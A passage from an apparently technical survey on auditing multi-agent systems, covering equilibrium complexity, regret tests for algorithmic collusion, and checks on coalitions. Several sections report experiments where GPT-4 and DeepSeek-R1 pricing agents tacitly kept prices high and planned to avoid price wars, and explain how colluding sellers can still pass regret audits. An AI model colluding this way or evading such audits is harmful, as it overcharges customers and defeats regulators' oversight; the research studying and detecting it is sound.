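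The result for quadratic payoffs does not depend on the PCP for PPAD conjecture. A second result covers games in which linear inequalities define each agent's strategies and payoffs are linear in each agent's own strategy. Finding a correlated equilibrium of these games with an exponentially small error is PPAD-hard without further assumptions, but hardness for an error of one over a polynomial relies on the conjecture. OpenAI had announced a proof of the conjecture, but Anagnostides and colleagues state the polynomial-error result conditionally until human experts have verified that proof. A third result, which needs no unproved assumption, is that an auditor who can only query payoffs, as in a simulator, may need a number of queries exponential in $d/\log d$.

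Larger errors are easier to achieve. Starting anywhere and applying $f$ about $1/\varepsilon$ times gives a fixed set with error ε. Each point on the path is the image of the one before, so the set of points and the set of their images differ only at the two ends of the path. For correlated equilibria with $N$ actions per agent, two learning algorithms from 2024 reduce average swap regret to about $\log\log(NT)/\log T$ after $T$ rounds. This gives a polynomial-time method for any fixed ε in many games with huge action sets, but the number of rounds is roughly $(\log N)^{1/\varepsilon}$. For $N = 2^{50}$ and an ε of 0.1, that is more than $10^{15}$ rounds, ignoring constants.

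Some structured games remain easy to solve even at high accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues cite an efficient method for games in which a fixed number of agents all see the state and play for a limited number of rounds.

### Checking fewer deviations

An auditor can also make the problem easier by testing only some of the ways an agent might deviate. Suppose a vector $x$ describes an agent's strategy, for instance by listing the probability of each action for each type. A linear deviation replaces $x$ with $Bx + b$, where the matrix $B$ and vector $b$ stay the same in every round and always produce a valid strategy. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) gives efficient methods for ruling out gains from all linear deviations, even if the game has exponentially many pure strategies.

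Linear deviations include some important lies. For games with several moves, *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (2023) connects these deviations to an agent that questions the mediator before acting. The agent can ask what the mediator would recommend in a situation the agent is not actually in.

*Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) illustrates this with a student who is privately either good or bad and sends one of two signals to a professor. The mediator picks a signal for each type at random, and the professor accepts whichever signal it picked for the good type. A bad student gets in half the time, whether they obey or send the opposite signal. An auditor who tested only trigger deviations, in which an agent reacts to a recommendation for its actual type by switching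 to a fixed plan, would find none profitable. But a bad student can pretend to be good, ask for the good type's signal and get in every time, which raises the student's average payoff from 3.5 to 5.

The linear test detects that lie but not all others. Suppose a mediator flips one coin to decide whether to recommend left or right to an agent of type A, and a second coin to decide for type B. The rival plays left if the coins agree and right if they differ, and a type-A agent earns 1 if it matches the rival. Either coin alone gives no information about the rival's move, so no linear deviation matches it more than half the time. An agent that learned both recommendations could compare them and match the rival every time.

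Low-degree deviations extend the test to polynomials in $x$. *Efficient $\Phi$-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows how agents can learn to avoid regret against them, and *Learning and Computation of $\Phi$-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) extends the ellipsoid method to restricted sets of deviations. A polynomial of degree two can compare two coins. If the rival's action depends on whether the number of heads among $k$ coins is odd or even, only a polynomial of degree $k$ or higher helps. The computation required grows quickly with the degree, since a general polynomial in fifty variables has 1,326 coefficients at degree two and about 75 billion at degree ten.

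| Deviations tested | A profitable deviation that the test misses |
|---|---|
| One fixed action throughout | Undercutting only when the recommended price is 4 |
| Trigger deviations | Asking for another type's recommendation |
| Linear deviations | Comparing the recommendations for two types |
| Polynomials of degree $k$ | Combining the recommendations for $k+1$ types |

A certificate based on one of these tests guarantees that no agent could have gained more than ε on average by applying any single rule from the tested class, given how the others played. It should specify the class, because a lie outside it could gain an agent far more than ε. The guarantee does not cover lies by several agents at once or changes in how the others would respond.

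### Profile swap regret and manipulation

One can also choose a test by the harm it should prevent. For example, an opponent may exploit an agent's learning method by changing its own behavior over time. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) cites an auction in which bidders use standard methods with low external regret, and a seller who anticipates this can take the entire gain from trade.

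They call an agent non-manipulable if no opponent can do better in the long run than by committing to one strategy and letting the agent respond optimally. For two agents with short lists of actions, this is equivalent to the agent having vanishing average swap regret. For larger strategy sets, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues define profile swap regret, which is equivalent to non-manipulability in the same sense. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two agents' strategy vectors in round $t$. The definition starts from a table φ that averages, over all rounds, the product of each entry $a$ of the first vector with each entry $b$ of the second:

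$$\phi(a,b) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(a)\,y_t(b).$$

One then writes φ as a weighted mixture of tables, each containing the products for a single pair $(x_{(k)}, y_{(k)})$, and adds up what the agent would gain by responding optimally to each $y_{(k)}$. Profile swap regret is $T$ times the smallest such total over all possible mixtures.

An efficient learning method can keep profile swap regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average per round goes to zero. But computing this regret from a given record of play is NP-hard, even in games where the only complication is private types. An auditor may therefore have to verify which learning method the agent uses instead of measuring its regret.

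Low profile swap regret also does not rule out profitable lies. In the example with two coins, φ does not record that the rival's action depends on both coins together, so the two sides appear to have played independently. The agent has zero profile swap regret, even though it could have doubled its winnings by comparing the coins.

The guarantee covers one learner facing one opponent. Collina and colleagues consider a marketplace owner facing several sellers that all use learning algorithms. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them jointly. The researchers construct algorithms that prevent this, but the algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The researchers also prove that no polynomial-time algorithms can combine low external regret with protection against joint manipulation unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem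 in PPAD.

### Welfare bounds that hold at every low-regret outcome

Sometimes an auditor can bound the harm from bad equilibria without computing any equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare at the worst equilibrium, where welfare is the total value that the agents and the seller receive. Roughgarden's smoothness method bounds this ratio by finding one deviation for each agent that would do reasonably well whatever the others did. An agent with low regret must earn nearly as much as its deviation would have earned.

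In a first-price auction for one item, let the agent with the highest value $v$ consider a random bid between 0 and $(1 - 1/e)v$, with probability density $1/(v-b)$ at each bid $b$. If the highest rival bid is $p$ and lies in that range, the expected payoff is

$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v} (v-b)\cdot\frac{1}{v-b}\,db = \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v - p.$$

If $p$ is higher, the agent earns 0, which is more than this formula gives. An agent with average regret of at most ε must therefore earn at least $(1-1/e)v$ minus the average of $p$ and minus ε. Every other agent earns at least −ε, because it could have bid 0. The seller receives at least $p$, so adding up everyone's payoffs cancels $p$. With $n$ agents,

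$$\text{welfare} \ge \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v - n\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the best possible welfare is 5 and each of ten agents has regret of at most 0.01. Welfare is then at least 0.632 × 5 − 0.1 = 3.06. The bound holds at every coarse correlated equilibrium and for any record with low external regret, so the auditor does not have to predict which outcome the agents will reach. The auditor does need to know the agents' true values, because an agent's regret depends on how much it values the item.

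Welfare can be high even when reports are dishonest. If two bidders in a first-price auction have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300, it is an equilibrium for each to bid half its value. The bidder who values the item more always wins it, so welfare is as high as possible, even though both bidders understate their values by half.

Agents can also collude even when welfare is high. In the collusive equilibrium of the second-price auction, the agent with the higher value still wins, so welfare is again at its maximum and the seller bears the entire loss. Similarly, in the example of two sellers with four possible prices, the customer always buys, so a higher price moves money from the customer to the sellers without changing total welfare. An auditor looking for collusion therefore has to examine prices and who receives the gains.

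### Truthful reports and poor joint decisions

Honest agents can still produce a bad joint result. Suppose two agents each see one of two fair coins, and an alarm should sound if either coin shows heads. An honest agent reports a probability of 1 that the alarm is needed if it sees heads, and 1/2 if it sees tails. A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities gives neither agent a reason to lie. When exactly one coin shows heads, the alarm is needed, but the average report is only 0.75. A system that sounds the alarm only when the average exceeds 0.8 would therefore miss two-thirds of the cases that need one. Testing each agent's truthfulness would not reveal this fault, because it lies in how the system combines the reports.

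Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, claims a stronger effect, that agents' best responses to such a scoring rule make the joint decision much worse. In 100 trials, no agent gained by misreporting under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between a reported probability and the outcome. Yet in a simulation of five agents with correlated beliefs, strategic reports raised the share of positive cases the system missed from 2.8% to 20.3%. Wang calls the ratio of these two rates, 7.25, a price of anarchy, but it leaves out false alarms and so does not measure the loss of welfare.

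The figure is also unstable. Other simulations in the paper with the same scoring rule, number of agents and correlation give ratios from about 0.25, which would be an improvement, to 32.

The theory behind it has a more basic problem. Wang defines an agent's calibrated belief as the probability of the event given what the agent knows, and the Brier score makes it optimal to report that probability. Yet in the main theorem, the optimal report differs from the belief. This is possible only because Wang also assumes that the true probability is the average of all the agents' beliefs, and under that assumption the beliefs are generally not calibrated. Even then, the optimal reports have the same average as the beliefs, so they could not produce the systematic underestimate that Wang describes. The two-coin example is better evidence that truthful reports can lead to poor joint decisions.

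## Testing for collusion from records of play

Pricing agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages, so an auditor looking for evidence of an agreement may find none. But the auditor may be able to obtain the record of play, which shows what each agent charged and how much it sold, and use it to estimate each agent's regret. A seller with high calibrated regret passed up profitable price changes, and the auditor can investigate why.

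### High prices in experiments with language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. It was told to maximize long-run profit, but was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through prices.

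Each unit cost 1. The competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium of a single period, was 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the second noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. Total profits came close to the monopoly level with the first prompt, and the average price was 1.69 with the second. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed that average. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

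Plans to avoid price wars seem to be part of the explanation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to earlier points, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by almost the same amount, so the content of the plans affected prices, not just the erasure of the notes.

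Other experiments suggest that these high prices depend on which agents are competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied, among other things, how far ahead they prompted the agents to look.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
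| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Evidence from real markets also suggests that both sellers' choice of software matters. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

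The experimenters had chosen the costs and the demand formula, so they could recognize high prices and calculate regret exactly. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, if both sellers charged 1.92, either could raise its profit for that period from about 34 to 41 by cutting its price alone to 1.66. An auditor of a real market has to estimate what the lower price would have earned.

### External and calibrated regret in two records

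Suppose two sellers with no costs each charge 3 and sell one unit every day. If either had charged 2, it would have sold two units and earned 4 instead of 3, so each seller's regret is 1 per day. External and calibrated regret are the same here because each seller used only one price.

They can differ when a seller knows something about demand. Suppose a seller can tell whether the day's customers are business travelers or bargain hunters, and each kind comes on half the days. The table shows its profit from each of three prices, given what its rival charges.

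| Price | Business travelers | Bargain hunters |
|---|---|---|
| High (3) | 3 | 0 |
| Medium (2) | 4 | 0 |
| Low (0.5) | 1 | 3 |

The seller charges the high price to business travelers and the low price to bargain hunters, so it earns 3 every day. The best single price would have earned 2 on average, so the seller's external regret is −1. But if it had charged the medium price whenever it charged the high one, it would have averaged 3.5. Its calibrated regret is 0.5, and only a test of calibrated regret would flag the seller.

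In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) use a similar example to argue that an audit should test calibrated regret. They also explain why an audit should not penalize sellers just because their prices move together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and each would raise its weekday prices even if it ignored the others. A seller can use such information and still pass a test of calibrated regret, as long as it chooses the best price given what it knows.

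### How the audit works

The audit needs data from only one seller. In each round $t$, the seller records the price it charged, the quantity $x^t$ it sold, and the probability $\pi^t(p)$ that its algorithm assigned to each price $p$. Hartline and colleagues note that cryptography can show that the seller drew its price from the recorded distribution.

The auditor then estimates how much the seller would have sold at each price:

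$$\hat{x}^t(p) = \begin{cases} x^t/\pi^t(p) & \text{if the seller charged } p, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Any one of these estimates can be far off, but their average is correct. Suppose a seller charges a price of 2 on a random tenth of days and sells two units each time. The estimate of daily sales at that price is 2/0.1 = 20 units on those days and 0 on the others, which averages to 2 units.

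Next, the auditor calculates calibrated regret for an assumed unit cost $c$. For each price $p$ that the seller used, it finds the replacement $q$ that would have raised profits most, and adds up the gains over $T$ rounds:

$$\hat{R}(c) = \sum_p \max_q \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^t(p)\Big[(q-c)\,\hat{x}^t(q) - (p-c)\,\hat{x}^t(p)\Big].$$

The auditor may not know the seller's cost, so it computes the seller's regret at each cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest. It then adds a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target regret.

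With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. A seller in between may pass or fail. If there are $k$ possible prices, the highest is $\bar{p}$, the seller sells at most one unit per round, and its algorithm always chooses each price with probability at least $\underline{\pi}$, it is enough to have

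$$T \ge 2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\bar{p}}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\Big)^2.$$

An algorithm that rarely tries some prices can meet the last condition by choosing a price at random in a small share of rounds. Suppose there are ten prices up to 1, the target is 0.1, and the seller picks a random price in 5% of rounds, so that each price has a probability of at least 0.005. For 95% confidence, the formula gives about 6.7 billion rounds, which would take more than 200 years at one round per second. More random pricing would shorten the test but reduce the seller's profit further.

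### Prices that the seller never tries

A seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, for instance to charge 2.99 but never 3.00. The original audit cannot handle such a seller because it requires every price to have some chance of being chosen in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by testing pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the record.

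The audit assumes that a seller never sells more by raising its price. So if the algorithm could not have chosen a particular price in a given round, the audit uses the estimated sales at the next lower price it could have chosen. Suppose a seller usually charges 3 but sometimes charges 1, and sells two units at 1. It could have sold at most two units at a price of 2, so it could have earned at most 4. If it never charged less than 3, the audit would assume that it could have sold as many units at 2 as the market could buy.

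A competitive seller that never experiments with lower prices can therefore fail the test. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this problem entirely, because some records are consistent with both high and low regret. They put the burden of proof on the seller and show that their test is at least as permissive as any other test that reliably fails sellers with persistent calibrated regret.

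The sample bound has the same form as before, but $\underline{\pi}$ now covers only the prices the algorithm might choose. In the example with ten prices, a seller that always chose between two of them with equal probability would need about 1.5 million rounds instead of billions, but it would have to show low regret under pessimistic assumptions about the other eight. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and suggest using the audit in online markets with very frequent sales.

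### How sellers can pass at high prices

A seller can pass because its prices would make sense if its costs were higher. In the record where both sellers charge 3, an assumed unit cost of $c$ gives a profit of $3-c$ at the high price and $4-2c$ at the lower one. Regret is then $1-c$, so an auditor who considers a cost of 1 plausible would pass a seller whose true cost is 0. Higher costs are a weaker explanation for the prices of the seller with two kinds of customers. That seller charges bargain hunters 0.5, which would make little sense if each unit cost more, and no assumed cost brings its regret below 0.25.

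Hartline and colleagues showed in simulations that this can happen even when sellers don't try to deceive the auditor. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how good each price is. After a million rounds they usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable correlated equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor using a threshold of 0.006 would flag this seller only if the auditor could rule out a cost of 0.3.

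These figures leave out the margin for sampling error. The sellers chose a random price in only 1% of rounds, spread over 19 prices, so the formula for the margin gives about 150 at 95% confidence, though no seller could earn as much as 1 in a round. With the margin included, the test would have failed any seller with such a record, competitive or not. The simulation is good evidence that uncertainty about costs can hide high prices, but it also shows that the formal guarantee is far from usable on a million rounds of data.

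An audit based on external regret would miss more cases than one based on calibrated regret, even when sellers have no private information. Hartline and colleagues (2025) construct a market where one seller uses a common kind of learning algorithm, which rarely picks a price that has clearly performed worse than another. The other seller can lead it into charging high prices in a constant fraction of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and their external regret goes to zero. Their calibrated regrets cannot both go to zero, because the record of play would then approach a correlated equilibrium.

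Prices can stay high even if one of the two sellers passes the stronger test by using an algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret, as Arunachaleswaran and others show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, which Hartline and colleagues discuss. For example, suppose two sellers have no costs, and one that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ sells $10 - p + q$ units. In equilibrium, both charge 10 and earn 100. If one seller instead fixes its price at 14, the other does best by charging 12. The seller with the fixed price then earns 112 and the other earns 144.

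Neither seller threatens to punish the other, and the one charging 12 has no regret. The one charging 14 could earn 121 by cutting its price to 11, so its regret is 9 and a precise audit would flag it. The auditor has to test every seller, since testing only the one that adapts would miss the problem. The auditor also needs to know the sellers' costs, because 14 would be the best response to 12 for a seller with a unit cost of 6.

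### Retaliation

The audit estimates what a seller would have earned at another price in the same round, with the rivals' prices held fixed, so it doesn't account for how rivals might respond later. In the earlier example of two sellers who keep prices high for fear of a price war, each has a calibrated regret of 4 a day, because undercutting would earn it 10 that day instead of 6. But undercutting would leave the seller worse off in the long run.

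Hartline and colleagues (2024) consider this result correct, because they define prices that depend on the threat of retaliation as collusive. For the same reason, they object to pricing algorithms that learn to anticipate their rivals' reactions. Their definition is defensible if the aim is to protect customers, but it means that a seller acting entirely in its own interest can fail the audit, and can pass only by ignoring a price war it has good reason to expect. American courts have hesitated to require this. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues cite, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

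The GPT-4 agents' plans to avoid price wars raise the same problem. An auditor could fail these agents for not undercutting each other, but the regret estimate alone would not show whether they were avoiding retaliation or had chosen their prices badly.

### What passing or failing means

US courts generally require evidence of an explicit agreement before they find sellers liable for collusion, and failing the audit would not provide that evidence. Hartline and colleagues instead propose a new rule requiring all pricing algorithms to pass the audit. This would be a per se rule, meaning that a violation is illegal without inquiry into its effects. The 2025 paper adds that regulators may still have to investigate a seller's costs, which would bring in the more flexible "rule of reason".

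A pass means that the seller's prices were close to optimal for some plausible cost, given the information those prices reveal. It doesn't mean that the seller actually had that cost, used all its information, or did not intend to collude. The test also applies only to a particular record of play, not to the algorithm that produced it. If a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and gets the competitive one, the seller should pass.

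Failing the test doesn't establish intent either, because a bad pricing algorithm can have high regret without colluding. Hartline and colleagues consider it fair to fail sellers who use one, since good algorithms are readily available. That argument seems stronger for software designed to set prices than for a general language model. Some of the GPT-4 agents charged more than the monopoly price, which a well-informed cartel wouldn't do.

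Prosecutors may nevertheless hold firms responsible for what their models do. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." Keeping auditable records of a language model is also difficult because the model returns a price without the probabilities of the other prices. A firm could estimate those probabilities by running the same prompt many times, but the audit's error bound would then have to allow for errors in the estimates.

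### Competition without valuable information

Some regulators would rather limit the information that pricing algorithms use or exchange than test the algorithms' regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study whether sellers could compete well without generating any valuable information. They call a correlated equilibrium information-value-free if every agent could earn just as much by always playing some fixed action. An agent's recommendation may still reveal something about what the others will do, but the agent can't use that information to earn more.

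In terms of regret, each agent must have zero calibrated regret and nonnegative external regret. The seller with two kinds of customers fails both conditions. If it corrected its mistake by charging business travelers 2, its calibrated regret would fall to zero, but its external regret would be −1.5, because it would earn 3.5 on average and the best fixed price would earn 2. It would still fail the second condition, even though it would be using its information, worth 1.5 a day, to compete.

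Every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free, so at least one such equilibrium always exists. With two agents and a full payoff table, a computer can find one efficiently. It tries each pair of actions, one per agent, as the agents' best fixed actions. For each pair, it solves a linear program requiring that neither agent earn more in equilibrium than its fixed action would earn. Two sellers with 100 prices each have 10,000 pairs to try, and the linear program for at least one pair must have a solution.

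Learning such an equilibrium is harder. Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has three actions and does not know when its payoffs will change. Suppose its payoffs over 100 rounds are as follows.

| Rounds | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| 51–100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

For simplicity, suppose the agent's learning method guarantees that it never has positive calibrated regret. It must play action 1 for the first 50 rounds, since the payoffs might never change, and it earns 25. In the last 50 rounds it can play action 1 at most 25 times, because if it played it more often, it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3 throughout. It also cannot play action 3 in those rounds, because action 2 would have earned more. It therefore plays action 2 at least 25 times and finishes with at least 25. No fixed action earns more than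 0, so its external regret is at most −0.25 per round. Avoiding calibrated regret has made the agent's actions informative about the state of the world.

In the full proof, another learning agent produces the change in payoffs. The theorem applies when that agent is a smooth learner, which shifts only gradually toward a slightly better action. Several standard learning algorithms are smooth learners. Against any of them, an agent whose calibrated regret vanishes will, in some games, stay a fixed distance away from every information-value-free equilibrium. The theorem does not cover algorithms that can change strategy abruptly.

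*Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Zheng, 2026) shows that abrupt changes would not solve the problem in games with many agents. For some fixed error ε, finding an approximate information-value-free equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if each agent has a limited number of actions and interacts with at most three others. The same is true of two-agent games with private types. The paper also proves, without relying on unproved assumptions, that an algorithm that learns about a game only by observing payoffs may need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of agents. This holds even if a central planner with unlimited computing power controls all the agents.

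Their proofs build on the matching games described earlier. In a correlated equilibrium of these games, each recommended number must be close to the average target when that number is recommended. If recommendations have no value, that average must be nearly the same for every recommendation. The recommended numbers therefore vary little, and the agents' average choices form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

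Anagnostides and Zheng find that agents can efficiently approximate a weaker version, in which external regret is close to zero but calibrated regret may be positive. Some standard learning algorithms do this automatically. But this version protects an auditor less, because sellers with low external regret can still pass up profitable price cuts.

Both papers criticize regulation that tries to stop algorithms from generating or exchanging valuable information. Hartline and colleagues apply this criticism to a 2025 US Senate bill and to measures from California and New York. They argue that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also prohibit algorithms that learn to compete, because these can generate valuable information without sending messages.

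This is a strong argument against a ban on everything an algorithm might infer from its own sales and profits, but a much weaker one against narrower rules. Anagnostides and Zheng quote US Justice Department guidance that firms should not set prices using insights from competitors' confidential data. A seller could follow that guidance and still learn from its own results, which is all the algorithms in the theorems do. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of software vendors that serve several competitors and of services that pool competitors' sensitive data.

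## Checking groups of agents that act together

The regret tests for pricing agents examine one seller at a time, and a proof of truthfulness covers only the case where one agent lies alone. Neither shows how much several agents could gain by changing their behavior together. To measure that, an auditor has to decide what counts as a gain for a group and which of a huge number of possible groups to test.

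### Two losing bidders that win for nothing

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction chooses the allocation $x^*$ with the highest total value, going by the bids. Each winner pays for the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. If $v_j(x)$ is the value that bidder $j$ reports for allocation $x$, bidder $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x^*).$$

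Suppose the auction sells items A and B. A large bidder values the pair at 10 and has no use for one item alone. One small bidder values A at 2, and another values B at 2. If everyone bids honestly, the large bidder wins both items. Without it, the small bidders would have won items worth 4 in total, so it pays 4 and gains 6.

If each small bidder now bids 10, their bids add up to 20, so they win. Without the bidder for A, the others could get a total value of at most 10, whether the large bidder gets the pair or the other small bidder gets B. With the bidder for A present, the other small bidder still gets B, which it claims to value at 10. The bidder for A therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for the bidder for B.

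| Bids: pair, A, B | Winner | Payments | Gains at true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2 | Large bidder | 4 | 6 |
| 10, 10, 2 | Both small bidders | 8 for A, 0 for B | −6 for A, 2 for B |
| 10, 10, 10 | Both small bidders | 0 for A, 0 for B | 2 for A, 2 for B |

A small bidder that lies alone loses 6. If the small bidders lie together, they gain 2 each, the large bidder loses 6, the seller loses 4, and the total value of the outcome falls from 10 to 4.

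In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same scheme in a hypothetical auction of spectrum licenses and note that one bidder could carry it out by entering under two names. They prove that losing bidders cannot profit this way if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. For example, if the large bidder valued each item separately at 5, each small bidder would have to pay 5 for an item it values at 2. The condition does not prevent deals that include a winner. A single-item auction always satisfies it, but a bidder who values the item at 200 still profits if its rival, who values it at 150, agrees to bid 0.

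### What counts as a gain for a group

In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can all gain by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay fixed. Many games have no such equilibrium. In the earlier price-war example, two sellers earn 6 each at high prices and 2 each at low ones, while a seller that undercuts a high price earns 10 and leaves its rival with 0. When the game lasts a single day, its only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price, but both would gain by raising their prices together. Competitive pricing is therefore not a strong equilibrium here, and the same would be true in almost any market where all the sellers could profit from higher prices. This result shows that the sellers could profit from a deal, but they may not have made one.

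*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) sets out several variants. A profile is $k$-strong if no group of $k$ or fewer agents can make a joint change that benefits every member. It is $k$-resilient if no joint change by such a group benefits even one member. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand deals that no smaller group of members would want to break. This suits agents that can talk but cannot make binding commitments. The low-price equilibrium is coalition-proof in a single day of trading, because either seller would break an agreement to charge more.

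*Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) defines a mechanism as group strategyproof if any joint lie that benefits one member of a group must harm another. The second-price auction does not meet this definition, because the second-highest bidder can lower the winner's price by bidding 0, without harming itself.

### How hard it is to check every group

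Given a payoff table and a fixed number of agents, an auditor can check in polynomial time whether any group could all gain by deviating together from a known profile. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017) prove this in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*, even for profiles in which agents randomize. The check has to include random joint deviations, as an example adapted from Goldberg and Hartline shows. Three bidders in a second-price auction have values of 10, 9 and 1. If they bid honestly, the top bidder earns 1 and the others earn nothing. The top two can't both do better with fixed bids, because only one of them can win. But if each of them bids a random amount between 1 and 2, each wins half the time and pays less than 2, so they earn at least 4 and 3.5 on average.

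Covering random deviations takes a lot of computation. For $n$ agents with $m$ actions each, the time bound of Gatti and colleagues contains the factor $m^{n^2+n}$. With ten actions each, this factor is a million for two agents and $10^{30}$ for five.

| Type of game | Check a given profile | Decide whether a strong equilibrium exists |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff table, fixed number of agents, no randomizing | P | P |
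| Payoff table, two agents, randomizing | P | NP-complete |
| Payoff table, three agents, randomizing | P | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Compact description, many agents, no randomizing | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ contains problems that ask whether something exists that survives every challenge, such as a profile that no group can improve on. The class includes both NP and coNP. Berthelsen and Hansen proved the result for three agents, and *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* notes that it holds even for zero-sum games.

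With few agents, the hard cases seem unlikely to matter much in practice. Gatti and Rocco (2013), in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*, attribute the difficulty entirely to equilibria in which agents randomize, and show that these require a coincidence in the payoffs. With two agents, the payoff pairs from every combination of actions they use must lie on a straight line when plotted. Small random changes to the payoffs would almost always break that pattern. In a standard collection of test games, Gatti and colleagues found that every game with a strong equilibrium had one in which nobody randomized.

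With many agents, the check is hard even if nobody randomizes. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given equilibrium is strong, even when each agent's payoff depends on at most three others. In such games, an auditor can still quickly check whether any single agent would gain by deviating. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (2012) shows that when agents can randomize, it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard to decide whether a strong equilibrium exists, even with two actions per agent.

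Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 trios, and about $10^{15}$ groups of all sizes. Larger groups also have more ways to deviate. If each agent has ten actions, a pair has 100 joint actions, a trio has 1,000, and all fifty agents together have $10^{50}$. Testing every joint action of every pair and trio takes about 19.7 million comparisons, which is feasible. If each agent can instead bid any whole number from 0 to 300, the same test takes about $5 \times 10^{11}$ comparisons.

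An auditor who estimates payoffs by sampling needs little extra data to check joint deviations, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At 95% confidence, estimating the average gain per member for 19.7 million joint deviations takes about twice as many samples as testing the fifty agents' 500 individual actions. The main added burden is computing time, since the auditor has to rerun the mechanism for each deviation on every sample.

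### How side payments change the test

Agents that can pay one another can profit from colluding even if the collusion doesn't directly benefit every member. Goldberg and Hartline illustrate this with a service that costs 100 to provide. The mechanism finds the largest number $k$ of agents that each bid at least $100/k$, and charges each of them $100/k$. One agent values the service at 0.99, ninety-eight value it at 1, and one values it at 100. If all bid honestly, only the last agent buys the service, paying 100 and gaining nothing. If the agent with a value of 0.99 bids 1 instead, all hundred agents buy at a price of 1. The liar loses 0.01 and the last agent gains 99.

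This mechanism is group strategyproof because the lie harms one of the two agents. But if the last agent pays the liar 1, both are better off. The deal harms nobody else and raises the total value, net of the cost, from 0 to 98.99.

If side payments are possible, the auditor should test a group's total gain. For a group $S$ and a profile $s$, this is

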